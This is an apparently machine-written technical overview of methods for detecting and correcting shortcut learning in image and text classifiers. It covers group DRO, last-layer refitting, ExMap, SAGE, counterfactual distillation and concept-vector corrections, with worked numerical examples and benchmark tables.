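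On CivilComments, most of the confirmed patterns were mentions of religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The largest effect, about 67 points on BERT, came from derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". An insult can be part of what makes a comment toxic, so this pattern may be a core feature. The removal test shows that the classifier depends on such words, but a person has to decide whether it should. When several patterns occur in the same text, the method usually removes them together, so Δp can overstate the effect of each. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time, BERT's dependence on interjections was no longer significant, leaving nine significant patterns.

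As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the method on two collections of film reviews, where words such as "excellent" predict a positive review because they express the reviewer's opinion. Removal confirmed none of the 5 testable patterns in one collection and none of the 8 in the other, with average changes below 1 point. The edits had to keep the opinion, so the result shows only that BERT did not depend on those particular words when other wording expressed the same view. BERT may still have relied on words of praise more generally. The method can't find shortcuts that are too complex to describe in a line of code, such as a writer's style or the topic of a text.

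## Relabelling, rebalancing and retraining

Once a test confirms that a classifier depends on a shortcut, the developer can correct the training data, the model or both. Many corrections involve relabelling, but researchers use that word for four different operations.

| Operation | Example | What changes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a wrong class label | A tiger labelled "tiger cat" becomes "tiger" | The network learns a different answer for that image |
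| Adding a shortcut label | A landbird over a lake gets shortcut label 1 | The answer stays the same, but the developer can form groups and balance them |
| Splitting a class by decision strategy | "Waterbird" becomes "waterbird, strategy 1" and "waterbird, strategy 2" | The network learns to tell the strategies apart, and its outputs are merged into classes afterwards |
| Labelling an edited image | A teacher confirms that a landbird with a lake pasted behind it is still a landbird | The training set gains a new image |

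Wrong class labels should be corrected before any rebalancing, because they collect in the minority groups. Suppose annotators mislabel 1% of the images in the bird example. About five of the 490 waterbirds on water are then labelled as landbirds on water, a group with only ten real members. A third of the labels in that group are now wrong, and any method that gives the group more weight also gives more weight to the errors.

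### Deleting images or spreading the artifact

The simplest correction is to delete every image that has the shortcut. For the source tag, this would remove about a fifth of the horse pictures, and any breed or pose that appears mainly in those pictures would become rare. Deletion fails in the bird example because removing all pictures with water leaves 490 landbirds and 10 waterbirds, so a network that always answers "landbird" would be 98% accurate.

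A better version deletes images at random from the larger groups until all groups have the same size. In the bird example, this keeps only 40 of the 1,000 images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list results for this approach on standard benchmarks. One is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its smallest training group has 56 images, so making the four groups equal leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. Worst-group accuracy was still 89.1%, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, which probably explains why so few bird images were enough. On MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 68.9%.

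The opposite approach adds the artifact to images of every class, so that it no longer predicts the class, though the network can still detect it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one variant of the correction method of Anders and colleagues. If 20% of the horse pictures have a source tag, the developer pastes the tag onto 20% of the pictures in every other class.

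Pasting in the tag keeps the core features, provided the tag doesn't cover them. But pasted tags have to look like real ones, because a network could learn to distinguish a sharp pasted tag from a slightly blurred real one. The method suits watermarks better than backgrounds or colour casts, which are harder to transfer convincingly. It doesn't work for follicle size, which can't be pasted onto a picture.

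### Giving the groups equal weight

Reweighting keeps all the images and changes how much each one counts. With N images in four groups, an image in group g gets the weight

w_g = N / (4 n_g),

where n_g is the size of its group. In the bird example, the weights are 1,000 / (4 × 490) = 0.51 for the large groups and 1,000 / (4 × 10) = 25 for the small ones. Each group then has a total weight of 250. The background rule still makes only 20 errors, but they have a combined weight of 500 out of 1,000, so its weighted error is 50%.

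Another way to balance the groups is to draw examples from each equally often during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on Waterbirds, MNLI and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA, but fell from 66.4% to 64.8% on MNLI. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training gave too much weight to the rarest group and too little to the others.

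### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Equal weights do not produce equal errors, because some groups are harder to learn. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g. The algorithm gives each group a share q_g and adjusts the shares during training. At each step it draws an image from one group, computes the loss ℓ on that image and updates the share:

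q_g ← q_g · exp(η ℓ).

It then rescales the shares to sum to 1 and multiplies the network's update by q_g. The step size η controls how quickly the shares change.

Suppose all four shares start at 0.25, the loss is 0.1 in the large groups and 2 in the small ones, and η is 0.5. After one update for each group, each large group has a share of about 0.14 and each small one has about 0.36. If the losses stay the same, another round changes the shares to about 0.07 and 0.43. Once the network improves on the small groups, their losses fall and their shares stop growing.

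If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, as in logistic regression, some fixed weighting of the groups would give the solution that is best for the worst group. A deep network's loss isn't convex, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a simple non-convex case in which no fixed weighting gives that solution.

Group DRO has almost no effect when a network memorises its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and changing each group's share of it makes little difference. Strong regularisation solves this problem by stopping the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried a much larger penalty on the size of the network's weights (1.0 or 0.1 instead of the usual 0.0001) and, separately, stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

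| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation makes ordinary training worse for the minority groups. A network that cannot fit every image reduces its average loss most by fitting the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. Group DRO prevents this. On MNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help, but early stopping combined with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 77.7%.

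Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test images. On Waterbirds, with the strong penalty, the smallest group lost 15.4 points and the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant chosen by the developer. For groups of 10 and 490 images, this adds 0.32C and 0.05C, so training continues to focus on a small group even when its training loss is low. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

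Group DRO needs a shortcut label for every training image and a validation set with enough minority images to choose the penalty, the stopping point and C. With two validation images in each minority group, as in the bird example, these choices would depend mostly on chance.

### Refitting only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues, requires far fewer shortcut labels. The developer trains a network in the ordinary way and then discards its last layer, which computes the class scores as weighted sums of features. The developer then fits a new last layer by logistic regression on a small dataset whose groups are equal in size, leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

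For example, a network could compute two features, b and w, for each picture, where b is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and w is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. If the original last layer computes b + 2w and predicts "waterbird" when the result is positive, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network misclassifies it as a landbird. In the balanced data, w is 1 and −1 equally often in each class, so it no longer helps predict the label. The retrained layer gives w a weight near zero, and the same bird scores about 1.

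Kirichenko and colleagues used balanced subsets of held-out images, because refitting on the original training images worked less well. Each subset had only 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. They fitted the layer ten times on different subsets, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unneeded features to zero, and averaged the results. They compared their method's worst-group accuracy with that of other methods, including on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments.

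| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

DFR nearly matched or slightly surpassed group DRO on three of the four datasets, without using shortcut labels for the training images. It lowered average accuracy by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA, as expected when a network stops using a cue that usually works.

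The method assumes that ordinary training has already learned the core features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this as assuming that the model learns features well and independently. Independence matters because a last layer can't separate the bird from the water if every unit responds to a mixture of the two.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the assumption with a network whose training images always showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy was only 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions. They had pretrained the network on ImageNet, so some of its ability to recognise birds may have come from there.

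They also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder image. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, logistic regression on the network's features classified the harder half almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched, this still worked if the lower half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. Shah and colleagues had studied only the case of a perfect match, so their networks' complete reliance on the digit is not typical of data in which a few images break the match.

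Refitting also has limits on large networks. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture instead of shape. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. One possible reason is that useful features disappear before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore selects features from all layers, and reports clear gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

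Small datasets are a harder test for DFR. Bender and colleagues applied it to classifiers trained on 1,000 images with a correlation of 0.96 between class and shortcut. If this is the usual correlation coefficient, it corresponds to groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490 images. For smiling faces with a watermark, DFR raised average group accuracy only from 51.3% to 53.0%. The network may not have learned the core feature from so few minority images, and ten images per group are also very few for fitting a new layer.

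### ExMap

Clustered explanations can supply the shortcut labels that these methods need. In *ExMap*, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) start with a conventionally trained network and compute an LRP heatmap for each validation image. They then shrink and cluster the heatmaps much as in SpRAy, looking for the eigengap among the ten smallest eigenvalues.

ExMap clusters the heatmaps of all classes together, which gave better results than clustering each class separately. It then combines each image's cluster with its class label to form a pseudo-group. With two classes and two clusters, for instance, the pseudo-groups would be landbirds in cluster 1, landbirds in cluster 2, waterbirds in cluster 1 and waterbirds in cluster 2. The number of pseudo-groups may differ from the true number of groups.

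The last step is to retrain with the pseudo-groups instead of the true groups. For DFR, ExMap randomly subsamples every pseudo-group to the size of the smallest and refits the last layer. It chooses the penalty strength using accuracy on the worst-performing pseudo-group, so it needs no true shortcut labels at any stage. No person examines the clusters, and the method balances all of them, whether they reflect a shortcut or a legitimate view of the object.

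Chakraborty and colleagues compared it with DFR using true group labels and with GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters the network's features instead of its heatmaps. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used coloured digits and UrbanCars, in which city or country cars appear with matching backgrounds and objects. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and all rows but the first use DFR for retraining.

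| Source of the group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits | UrbanCars, background | UrbanCars, object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 76.8% | 41.1% | 39.6% | 55.6% | 50.8% |
| Clustered features (GEORGE) | 91.7% | 83.3% | 71.7% | 69.1% | 76.9% |
| Clustered heatmaps (ExMap) | 92.5% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| True labels | 92.1% | 86.9% | 74.2% | 77.5% | 84.7% |

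Pseudo-labels thus gave most of the improvement that true labels did. Clustering heatmaps instead of features added much less, between 0.8 and 2.3 points. On the coloured digits, the two smallest test groups have 46 and 48 images, so one image changes a group's accuracy by about two points, which is more than the difference between ExMap and GEORGE.

The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence than it looks. The background doesn't predict the class in the validation split, which has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. Refitting the last layer on these images would discourage the shortcut even if the pseudo-labels were poor. The CelebA split isn't balanced this way, since only 182 of its 3,056 blond people are men. ExMap's 84.4% on CelebA is therefore better evidence that the clusters contain useful information about the shortcut.

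The choice of clustering algorithm made little difference on Waterbirds, where k-means gave 92.5% and spectral clustering 92.6%. The pseudo-labels also worked with Just Train Twice, a method that trains a second network with more weight on the images the first one got wrong. Worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with the pseudo-labels, compared with 86.7% when true validation labels guided the choice of settings.

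Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the retrained classifiers on birds without their backgrounds. Average accuracy was 78.5% for ExMap, 64.7% for DFR with true labels and 44.2% for ordinary training. They conclude that ExMap reduces reliance on the background most. But when Kirichenko and colleagues tested ordinary training on birds with a grey background, they found an accuracy of about 94%, so the result seems to depend heavily on how researchers train the network and replace the background.

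When both UrbanCars shortcuts are present, correcting one can strengthen the other. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy drops when the background, the object or both do not match the car.

| Method | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.2 | 14.2 | 69.0 |
| DFR, true background labels only | 0.3 | 29.2 | 33.2 |
| DFR, true labels for both | 4.6 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
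| ExMap with DFR | 5.9 | 9.9 | 30.7 |

A developer who knew only about the background shortcut would almost eliminate it but double the harm from the object shortcut. ExMap reduced both without labels for either, though by much less than true labels for both did. It performed worst on Waterbirds pictures dominated by people or other birds, because it is hard to tell which part of those pictures matters.

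### Splitting classes into finer labels

Instead of using clusters only to balance the data, the network can learn to predict them. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, do this with clusters based on captions and the classifier's errors. A vision-language model writes a short caption for each training image, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives, such as "forest" or "pond". For each class c and attribute a, the method computes a spuriousness score:

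γ(a, c) = tanh( | log( acc(c, with a) / acc(c, without a) ) | ).

Here acc is the classifier's accuracy on images of class c with or without the attribute. If the classifier recognises 98% of the landbirds with "forest" in the caption but 70% of the others, the ratio is 1.4 and the score is about 0.32. If the accuracies are equal, the score is 0. Because the formula takes an absolute value, attributes that mislead the classifier also score highly. For landbirds on Waterbirds, the ten highest-scoring words included "pool", "boat" and "beach".

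Each image then gets a list with one number per attribute, which is the attribute's score if the caption mentions it and 0 if not. K-means divides these lists into K clusters, usually three, and each image gets a new label that combines its cluster with its class. With two classes and three clusters, landbirds get labels 1 to 3 and waterbirds 4 to 6. The network learns to predict all six labels, and any prediction from 4 to 6 counts as "waterbird". Training draws equally from each cluster within a class, and draws more images from classes whose clusters differ more in size. After retraining, the method recalculates the scores and repeats the procedure, in case the network has switched to another shortcut.

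Without any shortcut labels, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.3% on Waterbirds and 81.2% on CelebA, compared with 66.4% and 45.7% for ordinary training. It was also the most accurate on NICO, which shows objects in unfamiliar settings, classifying 65.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 52.8% for the next best method.

Zheng and colleagues removed one component at a time on Waterbirds and found that all of them helped, but that balanced sampling within each class contributed more than the finer labels or any other component. Their comparison is also unfavourable to DFR. They report 80.2% on Waterbirds and 69.4% on CelebA for DFR with validation group labels, far below the 92.9% and 88.3% in the original DFR paper.

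The spuriousness score also has a weakness, because it uses accuracy on the training images. If a network had memorised them all, every ratio would be 1 and every score 0. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) replaces the captions with a search through the network's own features on held-out images. It looks for features shared by images of different classes that the network assigns to the same class. Refitting the last layer then makes it less able to predict the class from those features.

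### Generating images for rare clusters

Reweighting repeats the same few minority images, which the network can memorise. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) generates new ones instead. It represents each training image by its features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, and clusters the images of each class separately. The clustering algorithm, affinity propagation, chooses representative images and assigns every other image to one of them, without needing the number of clusters in advance.

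Luo and colleagues assign each cluster an artificial word, then fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on prompts made up of the class name and that word. The word comes to stand for whatever the cluster's images share, such as a forest background behind a waterbird. The researchers merge words that acquire nearly the same meaning, because a common type of image split into several small clusters would otherwise look rare.

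SAGE generates as many images as the training set contains, choosing a cluster for each image with probability proportional to 1/n, where n is the cluster's size. If the clusters in the bird example matched the four groups exactly, the probabilities would be 0.01, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.01. A thousand generated images would then add about 10, 490, 490 and 10 to the original groups, bringing each to about 500. After training on the combined data, SAGE generates a smaller set with equal numbers from each merged cluster and refits the last layer on it, as in DFR.

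SAGE's worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift, which shows cats and dogs with different household objects, compared with 73.2%, 44.6% and 64.2% for ordinary training. Luo and colleagues report that SAGE did best among the methods they compared that use no group labels. They did not include ExMap, whose reported accuracy is 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. However, ExMap benefits from the balanced validation split on Waterbirds, whereas SAGE uses only the training images.

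Most of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA came from refitting the last layer. Adding generated training images without refitting raised worst-group accuracy by 4 to 6 points on all three datasets. Images that Stable Diffusion generated from the class name alone changed worst-group accuracy by between −2.7 and +1.4 points, so the gain depended on which images were added. Refitting on generated images, without adding any to training, produced worst-group accuracy of up to 88.6% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 84.1% with 312 refitting images, 88.6% with 468 and 85.9% with 624, and a developer without group labels would struggle to find the best number.

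To check the clusters, Luo and colleagues calculated the percentage of images that have the most common shortcut label in their cluster. It was 93.7% on Waterbirds, 98.2% on CelebA and 72.5% on MetaShift. The method clusters each class separately, and leaving each class as one cluster would score 86% on Waterbirds but only 58% on CelebA. The CelebA clusters therefore separate men from women much better than chance, while the Waterbirds result is less impressive.

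SAGE does not use the classifier's explanations, so it can balance features that the classifier ignores, such as a bird's pose, and miss a shortcut that barely affects an image's overall appearance. Clustering the photographs did not reveal the source tag on the horse pictures, and CLIP features might not capture it either.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates images that expose a trained classifier's errors and has a teacher label them. Bender and colleagues use an image generator to make a counterfactual of each picture. For a landbird in a forest, the generator might replace the trees with a lake, so that the classifier predicts "waterbird".

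The teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the class has really changed. Here it has not, so the new picture goes into the training set with the label "landbird". If the generator had turned the landbird into a duck, the counterfactual would be true and would reveal no error. The algorithm in the paper adds only the false counterfactuals, although the text also describes adding the true ones with their new label. After retraining, the procedure repeats with the improved classifier.

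CFKD uses false counterfactuals to add new images to the minority groups, and nobody has to name the shortcut beforehand. It can work even when a minority group is empty. On the two datasets where Bender and colleagues tested a perfect correlation, CFKD still helped, while methods that reweight existing images had no minority-group images to reweight.

Because the validation images contain the same shortcut, Bender and colleagues choose the best version of the classifier by feedback accuracy. They make counterfactuals from the validation images and measure the share that the teacher accepts as true. A high value means the classifier usually changes its answer only when the class changes.

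Bender and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. In the simplest, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In the others, the shortcuts are a watermark for smiling, gender for hair colour, the hospital for tumour tissue, and size for the stage of ovarian follicles. The first four datasets had 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96, and the follicle dataset had 1,507 images. The table gives average group accuracy.

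| Dataset | Uncorrected | Group DRO | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 79.6% |
| Hair colour | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour tissue | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 83.9% |

CFKD also did better than two methods that change how the network uses a feature internally, one by projection and the other by a gradient penalty. The exception was tumour tissue, where the gradient penalty reached 81.3%. All the competing methods that use group labels were given perfect labels. After correction, the counterfactuals for follicles changed the inner cells instead of the size, which suggests that the network had begun to use the feature that defines the stage.

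The results depend on a good image generator. With three older methods of producing counterfactuals, tumour accuracy stayed at 55.3% or fell as low as 48.4%. Bender and colleagues attribute these failures to generators that favour features covering few pixels, do not reach a solution or produce too little variety. CFKD also helped less with a large network pretrained on tissue images. When only the network's last layer was trained, CFKD raised accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2%, and DFR to 73.6%.

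CFKD needs a reliable teacher instead of shortcut labels. Most of the experiments used an "oracle", a second network trained on additional data without the artificial correlation. This makes the experiments reproducible, but a developer who had such a network could use it as the classifier. Another automatic teacher checks whether the edit changed more inside or outside a mask of the core feature, so someone must outline that feature in every image.

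Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the squares, for one round and with a weaker correlation of 0.6. The human, the oracle and the mask all improved the classifier, and the oracle improved it most. A teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance, because the wrong answers became training labels. Judging the brightness of a square is also much easier than judging an edited follicle, which requires recognising the cell layers in an artificial image. A human teacher needs no training in data science, but Bender and colleagues consider it impractical to ask one for feedback on thousands of images.

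## Removing the shortcut from the model's internal representation

Balancing the data requires minority images, and generating them requires a good image generator. A developer who has neither can try to correct the network's activations instead. This approach assumes that when a source tag appears in a picture, the activations at a given layer shift in roughly the same direction each time. A developer who knows that direction can cancel the shift or train the later layers to ignore it.

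A cluster already provides a set of pictures with the tag, so nobody has to outline the tag in each one. Anders and colleagues developed two corrections of this kind, called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), and other researchers have since added variants.

### Estimating the shortcut's direction

The analyst computes one layer's activations for the images in a confirmed shortcut cluster and for clean images of the same class. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction from the clean images' activations to those of the shortcut images. Anders and colleagues estimate it with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the two sets with a flat boundary and as wide a margin as possible. The CAV is the SVM's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary.

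But the direction that best separates two sets of activations can differ from the direction that leads from one set to the other. Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to source tags and one that responds to horses. Clean horse pictures have average activations of (0, 2) and tagged ones have (3, 2), so the tag shifts the activations by (3, 0). Within each set, each activation has a variance of 1 and the two have a correlation of −0.58, so pictures with a high horse activation tend to have a low tag activation.

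For bell-shaped clouds of points like these, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance matrix within each set and μ₁ and μ₀ are the two means. Here the weights are proportional to (1, 0.58). Adding 0.58 times the horse activation to the tag activation cancels some of the noise and lowers the variance from 1 to 0.67, which makes the sets easier to separate. But the weight vector points 30 degrees away from the tag axis, towards the horse axis.

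The pattern estimate avoids this. It is

h = cov(a, q) / var(q),

where a is the list of activations and q is the shortcut label. If a share p of the images has the shortcut, the covariance is p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) and the variance is p(1 − p), so h = μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the two means. In the example this is (3, 0), which lies exactly along the tag axis.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety* (2024), measured how much the choice matters by adding a known artifact to images and comparing the resulting change in activations with each CAV. The artifacts were a hidden message in the least significant bits of skin-lesion images, extra brightness in hand X-rays and a timestamp on ImageNet photographs. In VGG16, the cosine similarity between the CAV and the average change was above 0.9 for the pattern estimate and below 0.6 for SVMs and three kinds of regression. Cosine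 similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Heatmaps of where each CAV responded did not clearly differ on these datasets, so a convincing heatmap doesn't prove that the direction is right.

A classifier's weights are still useful for detecting which images contain a shortcut. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) recommend SVM weights for this and the pattern estimate for removing the shortcut.

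Mixing classes would corrupt either estimate. If all the tagged pictures show horses but half of the clean ones show cars, the difference between the means also includes the difference between horses and cars. Suppose clean cars have average activations of (0, −2). The mean of the clean pictures is then (0, 0), and the estimated direction is (3, 2), about 34 degrees from the tag axis. Removing this direction would also remove evidence of horses. Using only one class avoids this error, but the resulting direction may not describe the feature well in other classes.

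### Projecting the direction away

The simplest correction replaces each image's activation along the CAV with a typical clean value. Let v be the CAV, scaled to length 1, and let x be an image's activations. The part of x along v is vvᵀx, and the rest is x − vvᵀx, or (I − vvᵀ)x. The correction keeps the rest and takes the part along v from a reference point z, the average of the clean images:

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz.

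In the example, v = (1, 0) and z = (0, 2). A tagged horse picture with x = (3, 2) keeps its horse activation of 2, but its tag activation changes from 3 to 0, the value in z, so the result is (0, 2).

If v is tilted by 30 degrees, it becomes (0.87, 0.5). The picture differs from z by (3, 0), and the part of this difference along v has length 3 × 0.87 = 2.60. Subtracting 2.60 × v gives about (0.75, 0.70). A quarter of the tag's shift remains, and the horse activation has fallen from 2 to 0.70.

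More generally, if c is the cosine similarity between v and the true direction, projection removes only a fraction c² of the shift along that direction. This is 81% when c = 0.9, but 36% when c = 0.6. A tilted CAV also changes clean pictures. For example, one with an unusually high horse activation, (0, 3), would become about (−0.43, 2.75). Pahde and colleagues call such damage to valid features collateral damage.

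Projection needs no further training of the network. If the next step is a linear classifier with weights w, the correction only requires replacing w with w − (wᵀv)v and adjusting the constant. With w = (2, 1), the tagged picture's "horse" score falls from 8 to 2, the same as for an average clean horse. But the weight on the horse activation stays at 1, so the classifier doesn't learn to make better use of the horse. Anders and colleagues therefore don't expect projection to improve generalisation. They value it for giving a fairer estimate of how well a network performs without the shortcut.

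### Training the later layers to ignore the direction

The other method of Anders and colleagues adds the shortcut instead of removing it. The developer can paste an artifact into pictures of every class or add the shortcut at an inner layer. In the second case, the method shifts the activations of randomly chosen images from every class towards the CAV during fine-tuning, so the later layers can learn to use other features. The layers up to the one with the CAV have to stay fixed, because otherwise the shortcut's direction could change during training.

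Dreyer and Pahde's group argue that this only indirectly discourages the network from using the shortcut, and that the network may unlearn it only in part. Their method, Right Reason ClArC, penalises the network for reacting to changes along the CAV:

L = (∇ₐf · v)².

Here ∇ₐf lists how quickly the class score f changes with each activation, and its dot product with v is the rate of change along the CAV. For the classifier with weights (2, 1) and v = (1, 0), the rate is 2 and the penalty is 2² = 4. Fine-tuning minimises the usual classification error plus λ times this penalty, with λ chosen by the developer.

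The penalty can apply to a single class, so unlike projection, it can reduce the effect of tennis balls on the dog scores without harming the class "tennis ball".

To correct all classes at once, Dreyer and colleagues give each class score a random sign for each image before adding the scores. Without the random signs, opposite effects could cancel out. For example, if a tag raised the "horse" score at a rate of 2 and lowered the "car" score at the same rate, the rates would sum to zero and the penalty would disappear, even though the network still relied on the tag.

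Pahde and colleagues also test a reactive form of projection, introduced in 2024, which corrects an image only if it meets a condition, such as the CAV detecting the shortcut or the network predicting a certain class. This helps protect clean images, but an unreliable condition can leave the shortcut in some images and remove useful features from others.

### Penalising attributions in the image

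Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), a method from 2017, applies a similar penalty to pixels. Someone marks the shortcut in each image with a mask m, which is 1 on the shortcut and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is

L = Σ_p (m_p · ∂ log f(x) / ∂x_p)²,

where f(x) is the predicted probability and p runs over the pixels. If a pixel in the source tag has a gradient of 0.5, it adds 0.25 to the penalty, while a pixel on the horse adds nothing.

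The method needs a mask for every affected image, whereas the CAV needs only a shortcut label. It also works poorly when the shortcut has no fixed region. In Dreyer and colleagues' experiments, it tended to fail on the hidden message and the extra brightness, and the corrected networks' maps highlighted arbitrary features. If the mask for a brightness shift covered the whole image, the penalty would discourage the network from using any part of it.

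Using gradients also limits both penalties, because gradients measure only the effect of very small changes. A network could have a gradient of zero at an image without the tag and still change its prediction when the whole tag appears.

### Muting features in a sparse autoencoder

A CAV needs a separate set of examples for each shortcut. Sparse autoencoders instead try to separate a layer's features before anyone has named them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of features, of which only a few are active for any one image:

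a ≈ b + Σ_k f_k d_k.

Here b is a constant, f_k is the strength of feature k and d_k is its direction. There can be many more features than units. Pahde and colleagues explain that this may help because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and several units may respond to the same thing.

If one of the learned features corresponds to the source tag, the developer can mute it by subtracting f_k d_k, the feature's strength times its direction, from the activations. For example, if a tagged picture has activations (3, 2) and the tag feature has strength 3 and direction (1, 0), muting leaves (0, 2). Ideally, the feature's strength is zero in a clean picture, so muting changes nothing. Projection can change clean pictures too, because it sets every picture to the reference value along v.

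The autoencoder may split one shortcut over several features or combine it with part of the object in a single feature. Someone also has to decide which features represent shortcuts, for example by looking at the images that activate each one most strongly. Like projection, muting these features removes evidence without training the network to use better evidence.

### Watermarks, mannequins and jigsaw puzzles

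Anders and colleagues first tested the augmentation method on the coloured digits from their clustering experiment. All the networks classified about 99% of ordinary test images correctly, but the accuracy of some fell to 10% when every test digit had the colour. After fine-tuning with the colour added to 20% of the images of every digit, the networks were almost as accurate on coloured digits as on ordinary ones.

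The results on ImageNet were more mixed. The researchers fine-tuned VGG16 on 100 classes for ten epochs (passes through the training data), pasting one artifact at a time into the images. They compared each resulting network with one fine-tuned on unmodified images, testing both with the artifact in every validation image. The augmentation clearly helped with the Chinese characters from "carton" and with the puzzle outlines. With the outlines, the comparison network's accuracy fell sharply, while the corrected network reached about 50%. The augmentation helped only slightly with the mannequin heads.

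The correction made no visible difference for the Latin-letter watermark and the rounded picture corners, because these small artifacts had little effect on either network. The garbage truck watermark also had little effect, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. Its cluster had been one of the most clearly separated, so a distinct cluster can point to a feature that hardly affects accuracy.

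Anders and colleagues then added the shortcuts as CAVs at the input, layer 4 and layer 10. When they added the CAV to every validation image, the corrected network was far more accurate than the comparison network for all four shortcuts they examined. Correction worked best at the input for puzzle outlines and at layer 10 for mannequin heads, which fits the earlier finding that features with varying positions and shapes separate better in deeper layers.

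This test used the same CAV for correction and evaluation, so it would give a good result even if the CAV described the wrong feature. The heatmaps suggest this happened with the ocarinas, where fine-tuning failed to reduce the relevance of the full coloured pattern. The researchers suspect the pattern varied too much between pictures or the examples for the CAV were not precise enough.

The same problem affects their tests of projection. They added the CAV to the activations of every image and measured whether projection restored the original predictions. The table gives average class scores for "stole", scaled so that the largest score for each image has an absolute value of 1. It gives average probabilities for the other two datasets.

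| Dataset and shortcut | Class | Original | CAV added | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, mannequin heads (layer 4) | True class | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| | "Stole" | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Skin lesions, coloured bandages (layer 4) | True class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| | Harmless mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Faces, shirt collars (layer 10) | Male | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| | Female | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

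The increase in the affected class when the CAV is added shows that the CAV describes something the network associates with that class. The recovery is much weaker evidence, because projection along v cancels anything added along v by construction. The recovery mainly shows that projection does little harm to the rest of the activations. As a control on coloured digits, the researchers projected along random directions instead, which lowered accuracy considerably.

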